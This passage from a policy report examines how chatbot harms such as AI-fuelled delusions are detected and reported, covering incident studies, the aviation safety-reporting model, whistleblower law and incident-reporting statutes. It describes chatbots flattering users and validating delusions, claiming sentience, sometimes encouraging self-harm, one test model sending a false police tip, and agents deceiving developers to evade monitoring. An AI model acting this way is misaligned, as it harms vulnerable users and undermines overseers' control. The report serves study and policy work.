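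Nobody has measured how much of the harm from chatbots goes unreported. The share may well be higher than for drugs, because a person with a delusion often doesn't think anything is wrong, and a doctor who routinely asks about medication may not ask about chatbots.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Since so many cases are missing, staff can't divide the number of reports by the number of users and call the result a rate. They compare reports with other reports instead. A common method is the proportional reporting ratio, one of four measures that *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* (2026) applies to VAERS data. Here it is with invented numbers for an imaginary chatbot, A:

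| | Reports that mention delusions | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 1,560 | 1,600 |

Ratio = (30 / 400) / (40 / 1,600) = 7.5% / 2.5% = 3

Delusions make up three times as large a share of reports on chatbot A as of those on its rivals. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 1.9 to 4.8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Under a widely used rule that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2001, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if it rests on three or more reports and passes a test for chance. The ratio for chatbot A would easily meet these criteria. The MHRA uses a more cautious statistic, which pulls ratios based on very few reports towards 1 so that a handful of odd cases doesn't produce the highest ratios.

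The ratio of 3 does not mean that chatbot A's users are three times as likely to become deluded. If A has 50 million users and all its rivals together also have 50 million, A's 30 reports of delusions are fewer per user than its rivals' 40. The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If another 800 people reported A for making them dependent on it, delusions would appear in 30 of 1,200 reports, or 2.5%, and the ratio would fall to 1 even though just as many users had delusions.

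Publicity can create a signal too. If 20 of the 30 reports came in after a television documentary about A, removing them would reduce the share to 10 of 380 and the ratio to about 1.05. The FDA warns that its database contains duplicates and unverified reports, and that nobody can use it to work out how often an event occurs. Hanna's case would count three times if her brother, mother and doctor each reported it.

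Even without these problems, the ratio could not prove that chatbot A causes delusions. People who already have unusual beliefs may prefer A because it is the most talkative. An investigator who sees a ratio of 3 should read the 30 reports, remove the duplicates, ask for the logs and check whether the cases began after a particular update. Tests with simulated users could then show whether A encourages delusions more than its rivals do.

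### A proposal for aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a similar system for AI, modeled partly on VAERS. People would report bad experiences with one named product, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. As far as they know, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

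The developer could run the reporting system. Its staff know when each update went out, can collect more data quickly and can fix the product, but they can also define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. A business customer could also run it, as a hospital might for software that writes up doctors' appointments. The hospital can't change the software, but it can warn its doctors and press the supplier to fix it. A government body or charity would be the most independent, but it would have little information beyond the reports and would have to rely on publicity or legal pressure. Many outside audits depend on foundation grants and end when the money runs out.

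Dai and colleagues leave open whether users' friends and relatives may also file reports. For delusions, relatives clearly should be able to, because a system closed to them would never have received a report about Hanna.

The administrator also has to decide what triggers action. Dai and colleagues imagine that reports of widespread, dangerous sycophancy in ChatGPT would lead OpenAI to restore an earlier model and review its tests. Repeated checks for such a pattern make a false alarm more likely. If each weekly check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 93%. Dai and colleagues point to sequential tests, which keep the overall risk of a false alarm within a chosen limit however many checks the administrator runs. They also accept looser methods, such as grouping similar reports by their wording.

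Combining reports can reveal who is at risk. Early in the Covid vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated among younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start. Similar analysis might show that an update to a chatbot is harmless to most people but dangerous to those who use the chatbot all night.

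In April 2025, ChatGPT's users created a rough version of this system by posting so many examples of its flattery on Twitter that OpenAI could hardly miss the pattern. But those examples were funny and easy to share. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of chatting, and Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI took no comparable public action. They suggest that individual stories were less persuasive evidence of a general fault, but acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix. OpenAI published its work on psychosis and mania that October.

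People could flood an open reporting system with false reports about a company they dislike, as they do with online reviews. Knowingly filing a false VAERS report is a federal crime, but a charity's web form has no such deterrent. Dai and colleagues also worry that too few people will know about the system or use it.

### What 185 reports of harm contain

The Human Line Project, the support organisation that also helped researchers collect chat logs, runs a web form that is the closest equivalent to a Yellow Card for chatbots. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses it received between August 2025 and February 2026. They removed duplicates and responses with too little detail from the initial 237, leaving 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 about someone else, mostly submitted by close relatives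 and partners.

Two raters with clinical experience read each account and coded each symptom, belief and outcome as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements. For delusions, the first two raters' initial codes matched in 70.8% of accounts, with a kappa of 0.52, which indicates moderate agreement. The accounts were short and often didn't mention how firmly the person held a belief, and it is hard to tell a delusion from an odd idea without knowing that.

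The final coding found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47 accounts), while 16 involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery like Hanna's. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship and 16.8% mentioned a lost job. Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide.

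The form probably influenced some of these results. Relatives had to say whether the person had called the AI conscious, alive or real, and had withdrawn from other people. That may help explain why both appear so often, and why isolation was 53.9 percentage points more common in accounts by others than in first-hand ones. The form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, 54.7% reported a psychiatric diagnosis, so in many cases the chatbot can't have been the only cause.

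Morrin and colleagues rightly call their work "preliminary signal detection". Everyone in the sample had come to a support group to report harm, so the results can't show how common such harm is among users. The study had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as much and stayed well. ChatGPT featured in 68.1% of the accounts, but it is also the most popular chatbot. No doctor confirmed the diagnoses, and people whose accounts don't mention hospital may still have been admitted.

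In the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. OpenAI had released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April, the same month ChatGPT began drawing on memories of past chats. These changes may have contributed, but chatbot use was also growing fast, newspapers had begun covering the subject, and a form that opened in August 2025 would naturally collect recent cases. Knowing the model versions would help to separate these explanations, but the form for relatives recorded only which platform the person had used.

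Two of the researchers have received OpenAI funding for other mental-health work, and the head of the Human Line Project is a co-author. The researchers disclose both ties, and the research team coded the accounts without the Project's involvement.

### What chat logs add

A written account relies on someone's memory of a conversation, so a log is better evidence of who wrote what and in which order. In the logs of 19 users that Moore and colleagues collected, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, a pattern that a relative could not have found from a few screenshots.

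The researchers wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. Two researchers checked by hand every message that the automated labelling had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, because the stakes were higher for these. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence. After the messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9% of the time. After the messages about violence, it discouraged violence 16.7% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence.

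Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. Users who are already attached may both flirt more and talk longer, so this isn't proof that chatbots flirt to keep people talking. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they couldn't compare harmful conversations with harmless ones. About 81% of the chats whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o, which makes the logs limited evidence about newer models.

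Both studies recruited through the Human Line Project, so some people may appear in both, which makes the studies' agreement weaker evidence than if their samples were separate. Hospital records are a more independent source. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This method can identify patients who never found a support group, but it depends on the psychiatrist asking about chatbots and writing down the answer.

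### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Only the company that runs a chatbot can search all its conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show certain signs of distress in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
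|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one user can show several signs, so nobody should add them up.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent would have had such thoughts without a chatbot, and some may have found help through it. OpenAI has had clinicians grade ChatGPT's replies to hard cases, but a grade doesn't show what happened to the person afterwards. To estimate harm, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all.

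The figures could also leave out a lot of harm, including cases like Hanna's that a filter might not flag. Weekly figures don't show whether the same people appear each week, so the number of people counted over a year could be much higher than the number in any one week.

OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms are a further difficulty. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users had suicidal intent, and a detector caught 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flagged just 0.07% of everyone else, that would add about 559,000 people. It would flag about 1.2 million people in total, or 0.15% of users, and nearly half of them would be flagged by mistake. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the error rates needed to check them.

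Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figure for signs of distress, 0.15%, to estimate the number of bad replies. They applied it to estimates of how many Americans use the main chatbots, then multiplied by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests. They estimated that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated number of conversations about self-harm tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such replies fell from 60% to about a third.

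The direction is plausible, but the totals are probably too high, because OpenAI's tests use unusually hard cases. The method also assumes that every other chatbot performs like ChatGPT.

### Public incident databases

Anyone can browse the AI Incident Database or submit an incident to it. The OECD runs a similar monitor, which automatically collects news stories about AI from around the world. Both rely mainly on journalism, so they contain far more reports of lawsuits and deaths than of lost sleep or failed exams. Mengesha and colleagues add that the databases are skewed towards dramatic events reported in English.

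One death can produce dozens of articles. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained, with a combined count of four. The same step reduced the 2024 matches from eight to one.

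These databases still show what kinds of harm are possible, and developers can use them to check whether a failure in their own product has already happened elsewhere. But they can't support reporting ratios like those regulators use for drugs, because editors' interest in a story affects both the number of reports and their subject. They also rarely identify the model version or include the full chat. Eight years after he began work on the AI Incident Database, McGregor writes that companies and governments have not shared their own records with it as he had hoped.

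### What a clinician can do today

A psychiatrist who suspects that a chatbot made a patient ill has no obvious official place to report it. British doctors can use the Yellow Card scheme to report problems with medical devices, including software, apps and AI, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *Yellow Card Scheme*. But a product is generally a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and few homework apps are made for one. The MHRA might therefore have no power to act on a report about Hanna's chatbot. The GMC's reporting duty also mentions only medicines.

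The situation in the United States is similar. MedWatch takes reports about FDA-regulated products. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the FDA had approved no chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder. Some new chatbot laws will require operators to publish yearly counts of crisis referrals, but those counts would not include a doctor's suspicions about a patient like Hanna.

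The most useful first step for a doctor is to ask patients about chatbots and record the product, dates and hours of use in the patient's notes. This takes a few minutes and lets researchers find the case later, as Olsen and colleagues did. If the patient agrees, the doctor can also help save the chats before anyone deletes them. The Human Line Project takes reports from people close to a patient, and the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions. The database's entries are public, however, and even an anonymous description might identify someone. A doctor can also publish a case report in a medical journal, which other psychiatrists are more likely to read.

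Only the companies can fix the chatbot, so the doctor should write to both the operator and the developer. Under US privacy law, doctors can tell a manufacturer about a reaction to an FDA-regulated product without the patient's permission, but they would probably need permission to send the same details to a chatbot company. A patient who still believes the chatbot is her closest ally may refuse.

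If Hanna agrees, her psychiatrist can send both companies her account name and the dates on which her beliefs changed, which is enough to find the log. The companies usually have no duty to answer, and the psychiatrist cannot find out how many other doctors have written to them about the same chatbot.

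## Confidential reports and near misses: the aviation model

A psychiatrist who writes to a chatbot company can describe what happened to her patient, but she can't know that a support agent misfiled an earlier warning or that an engineer weakened a filter the week before. Staff know about such mistakes but have little reason to admit them. Aviation had the same problem fifty years ago. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early and flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

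The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could ground them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over their licences, began receiving the reports instead. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), has since collected more than two million reports.

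### One pilot's report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes an incident he reported. He was flying in California when a controller told him to stay out of the airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call drowned out the part of the message that distinguished "remain clear" from "you are cleared". He thought he had permission and clipped a corner of the airspace. No harm resulted, but the same confusion could cause a collision in other circumstances.

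Accascina reported the mistake to NASA. The ASRS form has space to describe what happened and why, and a strip for the reporter's name and telephone number. At least two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading runway sign, they alert the FAA or the airport without naming the reporter.

NASA asks for the reporter's name so that an analyst can phone for more detail. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing, without keeping a record of the name. Analysts also remove the names of airlines and generalize any dates or places that would let a colleague guess who wrote the report. Many of the reports go into a database that anyone can search, and NASA reprints instructive ones in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*. A published version of Accascina's report could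 leave out almost everything except the two similar phrases and the blocked radio call, which other pilots need to know about.

### The limited immunity

The FAA sets out what the pilot gets in return in an advisory circular. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
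- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have become aware of it.

Pilots may file any number of reports, but the five-year condition means that few can avoid a penalty twice in quick succession. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the report as evidence against the pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department, reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and both to the FAA, with the names still attached. The FAA's waiver does not bind anyone else, so an airline can still discipline the pilot and an injured passenger can sue.

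### Why pilots use it

Accascina says he reported because NASA offered "a credible place to tell the truth". NASA could not punish him and had no commercial stake in the outcome. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The waiver gives even a cynical pilot a reason to file, and the bulletin shows that somebody reads the reports. Pilots, controllers, airlines and manufacturers took part in the system from early on through an advisory group.

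Nobody has tested these explanations separately, and two million reports do not prove that the system prevents accidents. Many pilots probably file mainly to protect themselves. Their motive hardly affects what others can learn, because a report that two phrases are easily confused is as useful from a self-interested pilot as from a public-spirited one. But it does make trends harder to interpret, since a rise in reports may reflect more cautious pilots rather than more dangerous flying.

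### The railroads that stayed out

NASA also receives reports for the Federal Railroad Administration's Confidential Close Call Reporting System, in which rail workers describe near misses. NASA removes names from these reports too, yet by early 2024 only 23 of some 800 American railroads had joined the system.

The main difference is who can punish the reporter. A train driver who passes a stop signal may fear the railroad's own disciplinary process more than the regulator. The rail scheme therefore requires each railroad to sign an agreement with its unions and the regulator, giving up some of its power to discipline workers who report. Airline pilots can report to NASA without any such agreement from their airline.

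Many railroads did not want to give up their power to discipline workers. After a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the largest freight companies said they would join the confidential reporting program, but talks then stalled over when they could still discipline workers. Norfolk Southern became the first of them to take part in early 2024, with a trial covering about 1,000 employees. Having a trusted organization receive the reports is therefore not enough when the employer controls the punishment and can refuse to take part, and AI companies look more like railroads than airlines in this respect.

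### Who would file at an AI company

Nobody at an AI company is in quite the same position as a pilot. A pilot usually makes an error at a particular moment, often notices it, and holds a personal licence that the FAA could suspend. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong through a series of decisions by engineers, testers and managers. None of them needed a licence to do the work, so a waiver like the FAA's would offer them nothing.

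Some of the staff who work with Hanna's chatbot would still have mistakes worth reporting. Suppose a support agent at the tutoring company files a message from Hanna's brother under "general feedback" and realises nine days later that it described someone losing touch with reality. The agent might explain that he had 90 seconds for each message and that the menu had no option for worried relatives. Once they read his report, all the other operators could check their own menus the same afternoon. An engineer at the developer might report extending the chatbot's memory without repeating the tests on long conversations, and a tester might report sensing that something was wrong with a model but not telling anyone.

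These people may fear losing their jobs, breaching a non-disclosure agreement or admitting fault in a report that a plaintiff's lawyer could use. An employer could remove the first two fears by promising not to punish honest reports and by exempting them from its non-disclosure agreements. Keeping the reports out of court would take a law.

In aviation, pilots' unions can press for such promises and advise members who are nervous about filing. Few engineers at AI companies belong to a union, and many of the contractors who label data or answer complaints have even less bargaining power. Unions can't force an employer to join a reporting scheme, as the rail scheme shows, but an engineer without a union has to negotiate alone with the company's lawyers.

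Hiding a reporter's identity would also be harder. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers. A report about a model that flattered everyone after engineers added a thumbs-up signal would identify OpenAI, and perhaps the team, even after an analyst removed the names. A useful report might also quote Hanna's private chats, so the analyst would have to protect her as well as the employee who filed it.

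Competition is another obstacle. Airlines are rivals too, but they fly similar aircraft through shared airspace, and one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. A chatbot company might gain customers from a rival's scandal. It also treats its training methods as trade secrets, and an honest report may have to describe them. Still, chatbots from different companies fail in similar ways with people who have mania or psychosis, so each company could learn from the others' mistakes.

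No single group of employees would see most of the harm from chatbots, because it turns up in families, universities and hospitals. Wei and Heim suggest pesticides as a closer parallel than aviation. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments each hold part of the evidence of pesticide poisoning, and their reports pass through a large network of agencies. Even the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation employee. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA, mostly through one system but also through at least ten others. A chatbot scheme could also have separate forms for engineers, support staff and clinicians, provided the forms used common definitions and someone combined the results.

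### Whether immunity would shield companies

In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the kind of protection that pilots get. He has a good point. The FAA waives a penalty against one person who made an honest mistake, while the airline's duties to its passengers stay the same. Immunity for an AI developer would protect the organisation that chose the training method, approved the launch and earned the money. Hanna's family could lose the chance to hold anyone responsible because the company had reported the failure.

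Flores also points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane go off course without a report from the pilot. Immunity is worth more when a violation is likely to be discovered anyway. Suppose a pilot expects a 20% chance that the FAA will notice a violation and suspend the licence for 60 days. The waiver saves an average of 12 days' flying (0.2 × 60). If a company thinks a regulator has a one in a thousand chance of discovering a failure in its private logs, a waiver of a $10 million fine is worth only $10,000 to it, which might not cover the legal fees for writing the report. Voluntary reporting by companies is therefore likely to work better alongside audits or complaints from users, which make unreported failures more likely to be discovered.

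A better arrangement would protect the employee but leave the company liable. US law does something similar in healthcare. Hospitals can send certain safety analyses to specialist organisations without having to hand them over in most lawsuits, but courts can still obtain the patient's medical records. A similar rule for chatbots would keep the support agent's confession confidential, while Hanna's lawyers could still demand the chat log and her brother's original message.

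Companies that want wider protection have a reasonable argument too. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, shares McGregor's worry that a plaintiff could use a candid report against the company, and adds that regulators and prosecutors could do the same. Lawyers may therefore keep the worst details out of writing, which would leave both other companies and the family without a good account of the failure. Protecting the analysis but not the underlying records would reduce the incentive to leave details out, though it would not stop a company from keeping poor records.

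### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most direct attempt to copy the aviation system is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, announced it in August 2026 in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including the chipmaker NVIDIA, the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, drafted the proposal and asked for public comments. The alliance had 120 members by then, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

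Under the proposal, organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would notify others affected, look for recurring failures, and turn them into advice. Reviewers would examine the whole system around a model, including its safeguards, monitoring and the people operating it. They might then publish a test or detection rule that other companies could run, which would be more practical than a general warning. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would also have deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

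The exchange would be closer to a club of airlines than to NASA, because organisations would report to a body built around organisations like themselves. The draft admits governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina supports the project but objects that it has no public, non-commercial intermediary. The Linux Foundation answers that no single vendor or industry segment should control the findings. That would stop one company from suppressing a report, but it would not help if most members preferred not to hear about a type of harm.

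Accascina compares the proposal to the management of internet addresses, which the US government began handing to a private-sector body in 1998. He argues that this arrangement took until 2016 to gain broad international legitimacy because its designers had left the question for later. He wants public institutions to help define incidents and spread the lessons, but not to have a veto or see confidential reports. He also wants the lessons published by default, with narrow exceptions that expire, so that a company could warn of a real danger but not decide alone that publication was unsafe.

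Who defines an incident matters a great deal for Hanna. The technology companies that drafted SAFE designed it mainly for security incidents. A group that included psychiatrists and patients' families would be much more likely to count six weeks of flattery as an incident.

An older proposal, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), suggested that a public body, NIST, receive voluntary reports from companies, researchers and the public, because it sets standards but does not enforce them. Reporters could share their names with staff only, and contributors might get fuller access to the data in return. The proposal covered events that harmed people and those that plausibly could, so Hanna's case would have qualified. The plan would have cost an estimated $10–25 million a year and needed money and authority from Congress.

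A 2015 law gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks. Congress has temporarily extended it until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035. The law covers the sharing of technical signs of an attack and defences against it, so it would not protect a developer that told its rivals how its model had encouraged a student's delusion.

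### The October 2026 federal guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It lists ten voluntary practices, from limiting what an AI agent can reach to notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer reports that the guidance creates channels for companies to tell the three agencies about incidents and near misses.

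Under the guidance, a "control incident" happens when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so breaks the limits its operator set or weakens the operator's oversight. A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Either can happen without affecting anyone outside the company. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that the emphasis is on models that are not yet released or have reduced safeguards.

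Hanna's homework chatbot did nothing of this kind. It answered her messages and probably broke no limit the tutoring company had set. The definition includes "implicit" policies, so someone could argue, at a stretch, that a homework app has an unstated rule against praising made-up physics. But the examples in the guidance involve acts such as unauthorised payments and contact with outsiders, not bad answers.

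Going by their published definitions, the two schemes would treat chatbot failures roughly as follows:

| Failure | SAFE | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot affirms a student's delusion for six weeks | Probably not, because it is a safety failure and not a security incident | No |
| A hidden instruction on a web page makes a chatbot leak a user's messages | Yes | Not as a control incident, because an attacker directed it |
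| A user gets past the safeguards and obtains self-harm instructions | Probably, as a failed safeguard | No, because the user asked for them |
| Staff find that a self-harm filter was off for a day, but nobody came to harm | Possibly, as a near miss | No, because no agent took an uninstructed action |
| A chatbot with email access writes to a user's university unprompted | Probably | Yes, if the action is significant and breaks the operator's limits |

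Even a company that promptly reports the failures it finds can't report those it hasn't noticed, and this would limit a reporting scheme for chatbots too. During testing in July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A conversation in which a chatbot flatters a user is much harder to notice than a message to the police.

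In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Hoefer describes the task force's interests as including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The aviation system works partly because pilots can tell NASA things they would not tell the FAA, so the agencies would need to make clear whether a near miss reported through the voluntary channel could reach officials who might act against the company. A support agent with a file of a student's private chats is also unlikely to share it with the NSA, because the NSA is an intelligence agency.

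NIST may eventually cover more kinds of harm. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop that also considered harms from misuse and malfunction. It lists incident information sharing as an area for future work. NIST's slides from that workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from formal reports to a government body. A scheme for chatbot near misses would be a form of sharing, because its main purpose would be to help other companies avoid the same mistake.

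### Protection for employees who allege wrongdoing

A support agent who admits to misfiling a message is making a routine safety report. If the same agent tells the state attorney general that managers ordered staff to delete messages from worried relatives, that is whistleblowing. A whistleblower alleges wrongdoing, usually by someone else, and wants an authority to act on it. Whoever receives the allegation therefore needs the power to investigate, which NASA's analysts don't have, and the accused need a chance to respond.

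Combining near-miss reporting with whistleblowing can damage both. Engineers will not describe small mistakes on a form that goes to prosecutors, and a serious accusation could sit unaddressed in a database meant for anonymous lessons. Croxton and colleagues wanted officials to minimise retribution against organisations that disclosed problems voluntarily, but treated whistleblower cases differently. They also wanted employees protected from retaliation, after reports in 2024 that OpenAI had used restrictive non-disparagement agreements.

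California has gone furthest among American states. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn what developers don't publish. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which forbids companies that train the most computationally demanding models from punishing certain employees who report a danger or silencing them by contract. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law also requires developers to report certain critical incidents.

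The largest of these developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

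These protections are strong but apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's requirements or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk", meaning certain kinds of event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thousand separate users with delusions would probably not count. SB 53 does not cover the support agent, because his job does not involve these risks and the tutoring company trains no models. California's general whistleblower law might protect him if he reasonably believed that deleting the messages was illegal, but it would be less useful to someone who merely thought the chatbot was dangerous.

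In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a secure whistleblower channel for people who work with AI developers. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and exchange messages with the staff afterwards. An employee might report that a developer had skipped a risk assessment that the AI Act requires. The EU's whistleblower directive, which bans retaliation, was due to cover breaches of the Act explicitly from 2 August 2026. Unlike NASA, the AI Office can enforce the rules, so its channel suits people who want to accuse a developer but would deter those who want to admit a mistake.

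In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and House members introduced a companion bill. Congress had passed neither by the end of the year. The Senate bill would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court, and a company could not use an employment contract to take these rights away.

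The reference to public health would make the bill much more useful than SB 53 for chatbot failures. If a tester had evidence that a model was worsening mania in many users and managers ignored it, the tester would have a plausible claim to protection without having to show that 50 people could be hurt at once.

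## Laws that require developers to report serious incidents

Incident-reporting laws require companies to notify the authorities themselves, whereas whistleblower laws protect employees who choose to do so. California's incident-reporting law has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of the models that require the most computing power, and laws in New York and Illinois will take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union and China also have incident-reporting rules.

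The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to report serious incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes existing laws that might still apply. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. None of these laws would normally require a developer to tell the government that its chatbot had encouraged a user to kill himself.

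### What each law requires

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Anyone who trains a "frontier model", using more than 10^26 computing operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2027 | $1 million per violation |
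| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised yearly summary, from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | State emergency agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised yearly summary, by January 2029 | As in New York |
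| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; 10 days for a death under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk rules start in December 2027) | Companies that put "high-risk" AI systems on the market | "Serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harm | National regulators, or the AI Office for some systems | No routine publication | Set by national law |
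| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Illegal content, or illegal use by a customer | "Promptly" | The "relevant" authorities | Nothing required | Penalties under other laws, or warnings, correction orders and suspension |

The three American laws share most of their wording. The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

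- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

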